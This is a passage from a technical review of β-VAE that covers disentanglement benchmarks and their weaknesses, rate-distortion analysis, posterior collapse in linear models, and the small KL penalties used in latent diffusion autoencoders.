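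The objective avoids this triviality because the decoder is limited. Given the code, it predicts each pixel separately, so only the code can carry information about how pixels vary together. For example, if each image has 1,000 pixels that are all black or all white with equal probability, a decoder with an empty code can only give every pixel a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 693 nats. A code that holds the colour has a KL term of perhaps 1 or 2 nats and reduces that loss to almost zero, so the objective favours it even at a β of 300. If the decoder could represent the dependence between pixels, its loss with an empty code would be only 0.69 nats, and any β above 1 would favour the empty code. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) reflects this in its notation, which sets an "encoder" information against a "decoder" information. Both stand for I(X;Z), but training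 replaces each with a different bound.

The analogy with VIB is also imperfect because the two methods define relevant information differently. Tishby and colleagues introduced the second variable, Y, to avoid having to choose an error measure. β-VAE's target is the whole input, so it needs an error measure again. It usually measures error pixel by pixel, so the code favours features that change many pixels, whether or not they matter for any later task.

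### Why β is so much larger than in VIB

VIB worked best on MNIST with β between about 0.001 and 0.01, while β-VAE generally needs β above 1. The difference comes mostly from the size of the other term in the loss. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses has a cross-entropy of 2.3 nats, so a code can lower the cross-entropy by at most that much. A KL term of 20 nats would outweigh that reduction unless β were below about 0.1.

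Higgins and colleagues' main test uses 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one shape. If the shape covers 4% of the image and the decoder gives every pixel the same probability, the reconstruction loss is about 690 nats. Identifying one image out of 737,280 takes at most 13.5 nats, so a good code can reduce the reconstruction loss by dozens of nats for each nat it carries.

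To compare settings across datasets, they divide the reconstruction term by the number of pixel values, N, and average the KL term over the M coordinates of the code. The weight on the KL term then becomes

β_norm = βM/N.

For the shapes, β = 4, M = 10 and N = 4,096, so β_norm is 0.0098. Without averaging over coordinates, the weight is β/N, or 0.00098, which is close to VIB's 0.001. The match is partly a coincidence, because a pixel and a class label are not equivalent, but it shows that the two ranges of β are closer than they look.

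Normalising β doesn't produce a universal setting. Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities, all with 32 coordinates. The corresponding β_norm values are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.65. The celebrity model also used a Gaussian decoder, whose reconstruction error depends on the variance it assumes, so its β is on a different scale from the others.

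### A dataset with known factors

Higgins and colleagues define a disentangled representation as one in which single coordinates respond to single factors and are relatively insensitive to the others. Checking this requires images whose factors are known exactly, so they drew every combination of three shapes (a square, an oval and a heart), six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released the images as a public dataset, *dSprites*, which became a standard test.

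With β = 4, the network used five of its ten coordinates. One followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, and two followed rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine. The other five stayed close to the prior. No coordinate followed shape alone. At β = 1, all but one coordinate mixed at least two factors.

The data suited the method unusually well. Every combination of factors appears exactly once, so the factors are independent, and neighbouring values differ by only a few pixels. When Higgins and colleagues widened the steps between values by removing some of them, disentanglement fell. The network still separated the factors on a subset of about 55% of the data that kept the steps small, so having fewer images does not fully explain the drop.

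### The 2017 score

To put a number on disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues proposed the following test.

1. Choose one of four factors at random: horizontal position, vertical position, size or rotation.
2. Draw pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of the chosen factor, and all their other factors vary at random.
3. Encode each image, using the mean of its code without noise, and take the absolute difference between the two codes in each coordinate.
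4. Average these differences over the pairs.
5. Give the averages to a linear classifier, which predicts which factor stayed fixed.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and random guessing would score 25%. Suppose each of four coordinates copies one of the four factors, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Two random values of a coordinate then differ by about 0.33 on average. If size stays fixed, the average differences are 0.33 for both positions and rotation and 0 for size, so the classifier only has to identify which difference is zero. The classifier is linear so that it cannot do the disentangling itself.

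| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| PCA, ten components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| ICA, ten components | 42.03% |

DC-IGN is semi-supervised and needs advance knowledge of the factors. InfoGAN, like β-VAE, uses no labels. It is a generative adversarial network that also maximises the information an image carries about some of the generator's inputs. PCA and ICA are older linear methods that look for directions of high variance and statistically independent components, respectively.

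The networks with β = 4 and β = 1 have the same architecture and their scores differ by almost 38 points, but each figure describes only the better half of the results. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds, scored each copy three times and discarded the lowest 15 of the 30 scores to exclude runs that had diverged. The reported figures therefore don't show how often an ordinary run does badly. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) later studied that question with more than 12,000 trained models.

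A second test, in the paper's appendix, used a linear classifier to predict the value of each factor from the code. Averaged over the five factors, its accuracy was 43.0% for β-VAE, 41.3% for PCA, 40.0% for DC-IGN and 21.8% for the plain VAE. The larger β again clearly improved on the plain VAE, but the lead over PCA shrank to 1.7 points. β-VAE was best on rotation, at 20.4% with 40 possible values, but PCA was about eight points better on horizontal position and about eleven better on vertical position.

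### Chairs and faces

The other datasets had no full set of known factors, so Higgins and colleagues judged the results by eye. They used latent traversals, in which they encoded an image, moved one coordinate from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and looked at what changed in the decoded picture.

On the chairs, β-VAE learned separate coordinates for viewing angle, width and leg style, whereas the plain VAE mixed width with leg style. The decoder could also draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination not in the training data. On the computer-generated faces, all the models separated lighting and vertical viewing angle, and β-VAE covered a wider range of horizontal angles than the others. On the celebrity photographs, it learned coordinates for head angle, expression, hair style, skin colour and colour saturation. InfoGAN sometimes found factors that β-VAE did not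 cleanly separate, such as sunglasses.

These pictures show that the method can find recognisable properties in richer images, but a few traversals from selected models reveal little about how reliably it does so with other seeds or starting images. The judgement is also generous in places. For example, one coordinate for the celebrity images runs from an elderly man to a younger woman, so it combines age with gender.

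### Too little pressure, too much pressure, and blur

For a code of a given size, the score rises with β and then falls. When β is too low, the code has more capacity than it needs and mixes factors. When β is too high, the code holds too little information to represent every factor separately, so it has to combine them, and at extreme values it can collapse. The best β_norm was higher for larger codes. Part of that increase comes from the formula, because β_norm is proportional to the number of coordinates in the code for a given β.

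Models that disentangled well often produced blurry reconstructions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) attributes the blur to information lost in the narrower code. Details that change only a few pixels are lost first. The sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes, so the usual practice of choosing a model by reconstruction quality or likelihood can pick a β that disentangles poorly.

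Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β either with their score, which needs labels for at least some of the factors, or by inspecting traversals. On the shapes, the two methods gave similar values. Training uses no labels, but choosing β by either method relies on human knowledge of the factors.

### What the score misses

The most serious flaw is that a code can omit a factor and still score 100%. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) shows this with a β-VAE that encodes the two positions and size but not rotation. When rotation is the fixed factor, none of the three useful coordinates has an average difference of zero, and the classifier learns that this pattern means "rotation". The score also leaves out shape, the factor that β-VAE handled worst.

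The classifier can also succeed when the coordinates mix factors. Suppose two coordinates hold the horizontal and vertical positions after a 30-degree rotation of the axes, so that each depends on both. Fixing the horizontal position gives average differences of about 0.17 and 0.29, and fixing the vertical position gives 0.29 and 0.17. A linear classifier can easily tell these two patterns apart. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, criticise the score for not checking whether factors line up with single coordinates. This may partly explain why PCA did so well. Kim and Mnih also found that the score kept rising the longer they trained the classifier.

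Their replacement keeps one factor fixed over a batch of images, divides each coordinate by its usual spread and finds the coordinate that varies least. A majority vote then links coordinates to factors. With four factors, a code that ignores one would score about 75% instead of 100%. The 30-degree rotation still passes, though, because each factor still has its own least-variable coordinate.

On this stricter test, which includes shape, β-VAE at β = 4 averaged about 0.73 over ten seeds. Kim and Mnih's own FactorVAE, which adds a penalty on dependence between coordinates, averaged 0.82. Both methods had trouble with rotation and shape. The 99.23% score therefore reflected an easy test as well as a good representation.

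### Two scores that later work used

The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, compares how much information the two most informative coordinates have about each factor. The gap for a factor is the difference between these two amounts, divided by the factor's entropy, and the MIG is the average gap across factors. Size in the shapes dataset has six equally common values, so its entropy is 1.79 nats. If the best coordinate has 1.2 nats of information about size and the next best has 0.3, the gap is (1.2 − 0.3)/1.79, or 0.50.

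A rotated code has a smaller gap because several coordinates share each factor. But the MIG also penalises sensible codes. An angle has no natural start or end, so a smooth code for it needs two coordinates, such as a sine and a cosine. Those two hold similar amounts of information, so the gap for rotation falls close to zero. The measure is still used. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports it for both the means of the codes and the noisy samples, with lower values for the samples.

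Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, instead train a model to predict each factor from the code and record how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. They report three scores, known together as DCI.

- **Disentanglement** is 1 if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if each helps equally with all of them.
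- **Completeness** is 1 if each factor depends on only one coordinate.
- **Informativeness** is the error in predicting the factors, so lower is better.

Separating these properties makes failures easier to diagnose. A sine and cosine pair can have perfect disentanglement but low completeness, and a code that ignores a factor has a high prediction error. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) notes that, in practice, the scores of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih require someone to intervene on a factor, whereas the MIG and DCI start from a table relating factors to coordinates.

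Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on images of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. With a linear predictor, disentanglement was 0.67 for the plain VAE, 0.66 for β-VAE at β = 6 and 0.75 for InfoGAN. With a more flexible predictor, the figures were 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91. They chose β by eye, so another value might have scored higher. Even so, β-VAE's large advantage over the other two models on the 2D shapes did not recur with a different dataset, architecture and score.

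### Transfer in reinforcement learning

Disentanglement would matter more if it helped with a later task. A robot or game agent that has learned "cans are good" separately from "the room is green" should still pick up cans in a pink room. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) tested this in *DARLA*. They trained a β-VAE on unlabelled frames, froze its encoder while an agent learned to act from the codes, and then tested the agent in changed surroundings without further training.

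In a 3D game, the agent earned a point for each can or balloon and lost one for each hat or cake. During training, it saw cans and hats only in a green room, but in the test they appeared in a pink one. In another task, the agent learned in simulation to reach for an object with a robot arm, and was then tested with either new camera positions and object colours or a real arm.

Plain β-VAE failed in the game because, at the β needed to separate the factors, the objects covered so few pixels that they disappeared from the reconstructions. A revised loss compared the features that another pretrained network computed from the input and its reconstruction, instead of comparing their pixels. This brought the objects back, but the loss was no longer a bound on the evidence.

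The table gives the average reward per episode in the new surroundings. DQN, A3C and episodic control are reinforcement learning algorithms. The arm results all use A3C. The "entangled" encoder is a β-VAE with a much lower β.

| Encoder | Game, DQN | Game, A3C | Game, episodic control | Arm, new simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (learned from pixels) | 1.9 | 5.3 | −0.4 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
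| Denoising autoencoder | 7.8 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 85.2 | 100.7 |
| Entangled β-VAE | 3.5 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Disentangled β-VAE (DARLA) | 10.3 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 100.9 | 108.2 |

DARLA has the highest reward in every column. The paper's headline figure, a median improvement of 270.3%, matches the A3C result in the game, where the reward rose from 5.32 to 19.7. On the arm, the improvement over learning from pixels was only 3% in simulation and 14% in reality.

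The comparison with the other two encoders is the fairest, because all three were trained on the same unlabelled frames. Those frames included every object in every room, so DARLA's encoder had already been trained on images of cans and hats in the pink room, though without rewards. An agent that learned only from pixels in the game's training rooms had no access to those images.

It is less certain that separate coordinates caused the improvement. Across encoders trained with different values of β, disentanglement correlated with reward in the new room at 0.6. But raising β also makes the encoder discard information. For the arm, the disentangled encoder used 8 of its 32 coordinates, while the entangled one used them all. An agent with fewer irrelevant details to rely on might transfer better even if the remaining factors were mixed. Higgins and colleagues did not test this with a code that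 was equally compressed but entangled. Freezing the encoder also did not always help. When they let it keep learning along with the agent, the game reward fell to 1.4 with A3C but rose to 13.4 with DQN, higher than DARLA's 10.3.

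## What does β control in a generative model?

An ordinary VAE maximises the ELBO, but two models can reach the same ELBO even when one stores most of the image in its code and the other stores none of it. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) explains this by splitting the objective into two terms: the rate R, which is the average KL term, and the distortion D, which is the average reconstruction loss, −log p(x|z). The ELBO is −(D + R), and β-VAE minimises D + βR.

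### Rate and distortion

If H is the entropy of the data, the two costs bracket the information in the code:

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R.

These are the two bounds behind VIB, with the image in place of the label. Writing out the gaps in both gives

R = I(X;Z) + prior mismatch,

D = H − I(X;Z) + decoder error.

The prior mismatch is the same quantity that inflates VIB's KL term. The decoder error is the average KL divergence from the true distribution of images given a code to the decoder's distribution. Adding the two costs gives

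D + βR = H + (β − 1) I(X;Z) + decoder error + β × prior mismatch.

At β = 1, the information term disappears from the loss. If H is 80 nats and both errors are zero, the loss is 80 nats whether the code holds 0, 10 or 80 nats. Above β = 1, every nat of information adds to the loss, which is why β-VAE depends on a limited decoder.

Plotting the lowest achievable distortion D against the rate R gives a falling curve. Minimising D + βR finds the point where the slope is −β, meaning one more nat of rate would reduce distortion by β nats. The curve bends when the decoder is limited, so different values of β can lead to different points. With an unlimited decoder and prior, the curve is a straight line of slope −1, and no value of β selects a single point between its ends. Kolchinsky and colleagues found the same problem in classifiers when the input fully determines the label.

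Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the tie with a small artificial dataset. A hidden variable took one of two values, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and noise limited each observation to 0.5 nats of information about it. A very flexible VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution but had a rate of 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise D + |R − 0.5|. It reproduced the data equally well with a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its code formed two clusters holding about 70% and 30% of the probability. Dozens of random starts gave nearly the same results. They chose the target of 0.5 because they knew how the data were made, which nobody knows for photographs.

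In their main experiment, they trained 12 architectures on black-and-white MNIST digits, with β from 0.1 to 10, for a total of 209 runs. The table shows results for one architecture, whose decoder draws pixels one at a time, each based on those already drawn. Such a decoder can produce convincing digits without a code.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Total | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
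| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Near-perfect copies, poor new samples |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Keeps the digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Keeps the digit and stroke width, redraws the details |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Ignores the input, good new samples |

Between β = 1.0 and β = 1.1, the code loses its information about the input, while the total changes by only 0.3 nats. The two models are nearly equal by ELBO, yet the second reconstructs an 8 as a 3. The best total in the experiment was 80.2 nats, so H is at most about 80, and a code cannot hold more than that. At β = 0.1, at least 75 of the 156 nats must therefore be prior mismatch. This explains the poor samples, because codes drawn from the prior differ from the codes the decoder trained on.

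With ordinary training at β = 1, at most one of the 12 architectures reached the useful middle state, in which the code holds the digit but not every pixel. Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, and lowering β below 1 when a powerful decoder does not use its code.

### β as decoder noise

The effect of β can be worked out exactly when the encoder and decoder are linear and the decoder adds Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ². Leaving out constants, the loss is

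squared error/(2σ²) + βR = β × [squared error/(2βσ²) + R].

The expression in brackets is the loss of an ordinary VAE with decoder noise βσ². Multiplying a whole loss by β doesn't change which parameters minimize it, so β and σ² act as one parameter. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, point out that this is true of any network with a Gaussian decoder of constant variance, linear or not.

The best linear code uses the directions in which the data vary most, as PCA does. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the solution for σ² = 1, and replacing β with βσ² extends it to other values of σ². Along a direction where the data have variance λ, the squared decoder weight is λ − βσ², or zero if this difference is negative. A coordinate therefore stays active only if λ exceeds βσ².

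For an active coordinate, the encoder's noise has variance βσ²/λ, and its mean varies across the data with variance 1 − βσ²/λ. The two add up to 1, so the codes match the standard Gaussian prior exactly. In the Gaussian KL formula everything then cancels except the logarithm, and the coordinate costs

½ ln(λ/βσ²) nats.

Since there is no mismatch, all of this penalty is information about the input. The remaining squared error is βσ² in an active direction and the full variance λ in an inactive one.

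Suppose the data have variances of 9, 4 and 1 along three directions, and σ² = 0.5.

| β | βσ² | Active coordinates | Rate (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

At β = 1, the three coordinates contribute 1.45, 1.04 and 0.35 nats to the KL term. As β rises, every active coordinate gets noisier and the weakest drops out first. Posterior collapse, in which the coordinates' posteriors equal the prior and carry no information, is therefore gradual here. It is complete only when βσ² reaches the largest variance in the data.

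The example's σ² of 0.5 turns the reconstruction loss into plain squared error, so people who use squared error often choose this variance without noticing. A reported β is hard to interpret without knowing this variance and the scale of the pixels. For example, storing pixel values as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every λ by 65,025, so the same β compresses far less.

Kim and Lee separated the two parameters by setting σ² to the value that best fits the current reconstruction errors and leaving β free. They trained small networks on photographs of celebrities, five times for each setting. The table gives their average Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using features from another network. Lower is better. The last column gives the lower bound on the log-likelihood of test images, where higher is better.

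| β | FID, fixed variance | FID, fitted variance | Likelihood bound, fitted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 151.7 | 130.2 | 12,996 |
| 1 | 126.4 | 90.8 | 14,384 |
| 10 | 149.4 | 73.7 | 13,205 |
| 100 | 235.8 | 106.2 | 7,668 |

The likelihood bound is best at β = 1, where training maximises exactly that bound. The samples, however, are best at β = 10, which also gave the best FID on MNIST. One likely reason is that β also multiplies the prior mismatch, so a larger value brings the training codes closer to the distribution from which new samples are drawn. β is therefore still useful once the noise level is right, but its best value depends on whether the goal is likelihood or sample quality.

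### When the decoder learns its own covariance

Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) also study a linear VAE in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, but they prove that its code collapses for every β above 1, however much the data vary. The apparent contradiction arises because their decoder learns a full covariance matrix for its noise, which describes how strongly every pair of pixels varies together.

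Updating the code and the noise in turn shows how this happens. Suppose a direction has λ = 9, with β = 2 and an initial noise of σ² = 0.5. The best code leaves a squared error of βσ² = 1, and the decoder's noise rises to match it. The next code leaves an error of 2, the noise rises to 2, and the following rounds give 4 and 8. Now βσ² is 16, which is more than 9, so the coordinate switches off. With any β above 1, the noise grows by a factor of β each round until this happens. The proof by Vu and colleagues has the same structure, with the encoder's weights shrinking by a factor of β at each step.

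The two results agree because the threshold stays at λ = βσ² when the noise is fixed, while learned noise moves the threshold until no direction passes it. The rate-distortion formula gives the same answer. Because the data are Gaussian, a decoder with a full covariance can model their distribution exactly without a code. The decoder error is then zero, and (β − 1) I(X;Z) is the only remaining term that depends on the amount of information in the code.

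This makes the theorem a poor guide to most image models. A full covariance matrix for a 64-by-64 grey image has about 8.4 million separate entries, and ordinary VAEs don't learn one. Kim and Lee's decoder learned only one variance for each image, which cannot describe how pixels vary together, and the model's code was still useful at β = 10. In Vu and colleagues' deep networks, the decoder predicted each pixel separately, and the decline at high β was gradual instead of starting abruptly at β = 1, which fits the fixed-noise account better.

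Their remedy adds a second reconstruction penalty, w times the squared error, which the learned noise cannot cancel. Solving their equations for a single direction shows that, for β above 1, the remaining error is (β − 1)/(2w), and the coordinate stays in use as long as β is below 1 + 2wλ. With λ = 9, adding the penalty at w = 1 raises this threshold from 1 to 19.

Vu and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial data with 100 observed values, five factors and ten code coordinates, using 50 random starts per setting. Under two training methods, the code collapsed above β = 1 without the extra penalty, but it remained informative even at β = 32 when the penalty was added. They then trained deep networks on dSprites, computer-generated 3D shapes, and photographs of a robot arm, with β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds. They trained for 150,000 steps without the penalty and another 50,000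 with it. Adding the penalty improved reconstructions and reduced the drop in disentanglement scores at high β.

It is less clear that the second penalty does anything that a smaller β could not. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ², it does not, because adding w times the squared error is equivalent to dividing β by 1 + 2wσ². The equivalence isn't exact for the deep networks, which used a different pixel loss, but the penalty still mainly raises the weight of reconstruction relative to the KL term. The penalty conveniently widens the range of workable β, but showing a further benefit would require comparing the best result over all β with and without it.

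The paper also explains that the mutual information gap falls to zero when the code is empty. A low score at high β can therefore mean that the code has lost the factors rather than mixed them.

### Does more data prevent collapse?

Ichikawa and Hukushima studied how the collapse threshold depends on training set size in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023). Their data have a signal of strength ρ along one hidden direction and background noise of strength η in every direction, and they fix the decoder noise at 1. With unlimited data, the code collapses once β reaches ρ + η, and below that the rate is ½ ln[(ρ + η)/β]. This matches the linear result, since the variance along the signal direction is ρ + η.

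The network recovers nothing until the number of training examples passes a threshold, and a larger β raises that threshold. Once β exceeds ρ + η, no amount of data is enough. An ordinary penalty on large weights differs because enough data eventually outweigh it.

With plenty of data, the best β equals η, the background noise level. The squared decoder weight is ρ + η − β, so at β = η it equals ρ and the decoder reproduces the signal at its true strength. When ρ and η were both 1, the best β tested was 1.5 with few examples and fell to 1 as the dataset grew.

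These formulas rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but isn't a proof. Ichikawa and Hukushima's *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) later derived the same collapse threshold rigorously for gradient descent that uses each example once. It also covers a code with one more coordinate than the signal needs. When β is below η, the spare coordinate encodes background noise, as the linear threshold predicts for a direction whose variance is η. When β is between η and ρ + η, the network encodes only the signal.

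Real images have no single signal and noise level, so the theory can't supply an exact β. But Ichikawa and Hukushima saw the predicted pattern in small nonlinear networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The collapse threshold rose with the number of training images, and the best β for FID fell towards an estimate of the noise level. β should therefore be tuned again after a large change in dataset size.

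### Remedies for posterior collapse

KL annealing, which strengthens the penalty gradually and also helps classifiers, dates from a 2015 paper on text models by Bowman and colleagues. For the linear VAE, Ichikawa and Hukushima proved that annealing leaves the network in the same final state as a constant β. A well-chosen schedule reaches that state faster, while a very slow one delays it. So, as in classifiers, annealing cannot change the threshold, but it should help when the decoder is powerful and the objective is almost the same for full and empty codes. Alemi and colleagues needed annealing to get their powerful decoders to use the code at all on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

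"Free bits", from a 2016 paper by Kingma and colleagues, gives each coordinate or group of coordinates an allowance κ that the loss does not penalise. It replaces the KL term by

Σⱼ max(κ, KLⱼ),

where KLⱼ is the average KL for coordinate j. With κ = 0.5 nats and β = 4 in the three-direction example, the strongest coordinate stays at 0.75 nats. The second rises from 0.35 to 0.5, and the third, which was off, also fills its allowance, for a total of 1.75 nats. The drawback is that the loss gives no reason to leave an allowance unused. A coordinate can spend it on background noise as easily as on signal.

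A target rate applies to the code as a whole. The loss D + |R − target|, which recovered the hidden variable in the artificial dataset, penalises codes that hold too little or too much information. Burgess and colleagues use a similar target that rises during training to try to separate factors. Someone still has to choose the target, but a rate in nats is easier to compare across models than β, whose meaning depends on the decoder.

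Bae and colleagues avoid choosing β in advance by training a single network to handle every β from 0.01 to 10. Each training step uses a random β from this range, and every layer multiplies its outputs by factors computed from log β. The linear solution motivates this design. With σ² = 1, the best decoder weight is √(λ − β), which equals √λ × √(1 − β/λ), so one stored weight multiplied by a factor that depends on β covers the whole range.

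Training the single network took 5,040 seconds on one benchmark, compared with 38,492 seconds for eight separate β-VAEs. Its rate-distortion curves were about as good as those of the separate models, and better on MNIST, Omniglot and the celebrity photographs. It also had fewer inactive coordinates at high β. The collapse threshold remains, but a user can see where it lies and choose β after training.

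### The tiny penalty in image generators

VAEs are most widely used today in latent diffusion models, which generate images and video. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into data through many small steps. Doing this for every pixel takes a lot of computation, so developers usually first train an autoencoder to compress images into smaller codes. They then freeze the autoencoder and train the diffusion model to generate codes, which the decoder turns into images.

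The KL term has a different purpose in latent diffusion. New codes come from the diffusion model rather than the prior, so their distribution only has to be easy for that model to learn and need not match a standard Gaussian. Rombach and colleagues, who introduced latent diffusion in 2022, used a KL weight of about one millionth, and *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests the same value.

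In the linear model with σ² = 0.5, a β of one millionth keeps every direction whose variance exceeds 0.0000005. A direction with variance 1 would carry 7.3 nats, and the encoder's noise would have a standard deviation of 0.0007. Real image autoencoders also train on losses that measure perceived quality, so these figures are only a rough guide, but posterior collapse is clearly not a concern at this weight. The penalty also does little to hold the codes near the prior. According to *Exploring Representation-Aligned Latent Space for Better Generation* (2025), the codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder range from about −66 to 68, whereas values from a standard Gaussian rarely go beyond ±4. The codes of that paper's own autoencoder, trained with a weight of 0.00002, stayed between −7 and 11, though it was also trained to match another network's features.

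A KL term also doesn't guarantee codes that suit both the decoder and the diffusion model. In *SpeeDiff*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) train the autoencoder and the diffusion model together. When they added only the diffusion loss to the usual autoencoder loss, which includes a KL term, the codes bunched into a few narrow peaks. The diffusion model could predict these codes easily, but they had lost much of the information the decoder needs to rebuild images. The FID was 33.95. Adding a loss that compares the diffusion model's decoded predictions with the original pixels lowered it to 5.79.

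Recent experiments suggest that a small penalty can still help when an autoencoder compresses pixels, but the evidence is thin. For video, *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports that a penalty of one millionth improved a reconstruction-trained autoencoder on every measure except pixel error on unfamiliar data. In *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026), a weight of 0.0001 gave an FID of 63.6 on small celebrity images, compared with 66.1 for a plain autoencoder. Both comparisons used a single training seed, and the second calculated FID from only 2,048 samples, so its narrow FID lead could be chance. The second paper presents this result as an exception to its preference for autoencoders without a KL term.

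The penalty has done worse on data other than pixels. *REGLUE Your Latents with Global and Local Semantics for Entangled Diffusion* (2025) compresses the features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, to 16 channels. Each increase in the KL weight made the generated images worse and objects harder to recognise from the code, and plain squared error worked best. These features already leave out much pixel detail, so a further penalty may mostly remove content the generator needs. *CADCrafter* (2025), which generates computer-aided design models from images, found that a KL weight of 0.00001 had little effect on the autoencoder and did not help the diffusion model, so the final system omits the penalty.

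Comparing these weights directly is risky. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) argues that the total KL grows with the number of coordinates, so a larger code needs a smaller β for the same pressure on each coordinate. The linear model does not support that correction, because each coordinate in it faces the same threshold regardless of how many there are. But whether a program sums or averages each loss term can change what β means. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so if a program averages the squared error over those values but sums the KL term, a weight of one millionth acts like a β of about 0.2 with both terms summed.

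Other regularisers may also work better. *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders* (2025) adds a term that makes a shrunken code decode to a shrunken image, which discourages the code from storing fine detail in a form that diffusion models handle badly. The researchers fine-tuned the autoencoder of Flux, a text-to-image model, with this term for 10,000 steps. A diffusion model trained on the new codes had an FID 19% lower than one trained on the original autoencoder's codes. Its FID was 8% lower than with an autoencoder given the same extra training without the new term, which is the fairer measure of the term's effect.

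## Why should the penalty give each factor its own coordinate?

Limiting the information in a code does not obviously give each factor its own coordinate. Suppose one coordinate holds an object's horizontal position and another holds its vertical position. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two coordinates that each mix both positions. The rotated code carries the same information about the image, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation rebuilds the image just as well. The standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation, so it favours neither code, yet β-VAE often finds the unmixed one.

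Researchers have investigated three possible causes: the code's limited capacity, the statistical independence of its coordinates, and the form of the encoder's noise.

### A tight budget

Burgess and colleagues argue that a strong penalty favours a smooth code, in which neighbouring points decode to similar images. The KL term falls when the noisy codes of different images overlap, but the decoder then confuses those images, which adds the least reconstruction error when they look alike. The group tested this on pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in position. A VAE with β = 1 spread the two position factors over four coordinates, with abrupt jumps in places, while one with β = 150 used two smooth coordinates.

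"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" also argues that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. If a decoder draws a shape a few pixels from its true place, many pixels come out wrong, whereas a small error in rotation affects only the edges. When the code can carry only a little information, the network should therefore encode position first.

To check the order in which a model encodes the factors, "Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" trained a decoder on dSprites with the true factors as input instead of an encoder's output. Each factor had its own channel with a learned scale and noise level. Training held the total KL close to a target that rose from 0.5 to 25 nats.

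| Total KL | What the decoder reproduces |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | Position |
| 7.3 nats | Position and size |
| 15.4 nats | Position, size and shape |
| 23.8 nats | Position, size, shape and rotation |

Below 5 nats, horizontal and vertical position split the whole budget equally, and size began to receive some of it at about 6 nats. Similarly, in the linear model, the strongest directions enter the code first as β falls. However, the KL values overstate the information. Identifying a dSprites image takes at most 13.5 nats, so at least 10.3 of the 23.8 nats must be mismatch with the prior.

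This experiment explains which factors a small code should hold, but not why each should have its own coordinate, because the researchers gave each factor its own channel from the start. Burgess and colleagues recognise that smoothness alone would not stop the axes from rotating. They suggest that the factors also need different amounts of precision, and that the encoder can set precision only along individual coordinates.

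They turned the idea of a growing budget into a training schedule for β-VAE, with the loss

distortion + γ |KL − C|.

On dSprites, "Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" set γ to 1,000 and raised the target C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps. For photographs of celebrities, it raised C to 50 nats. The large γ keeps the KL term close to C. The network can settle on a coordinate for position while nothing else is worth encoding, then add the other factors as C rises.

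On a coloured version of dSprites, the trained network had separate coordinates for position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. That would remove much of β-VAE's trade-off between separating factors and producing sharp reconstructions. But the only evidence is latent traversals, with no scores or count of how many seeds succeeded.

Wu, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement*, point out that as the budget grows in this approach, information about a factor that already has its own coordinate can leak into others. They observed this in DynamicVAE, a later method that raises capacity by adjusting β automatically. The leak does not seem to have done much harm, though. DynamicVAE's average mutual information gap (MIG) on dSprites was 0.35, compared with 0.17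 for a β-VAE at β = 6, and its reconstruction error was less than half the β-VAE's.

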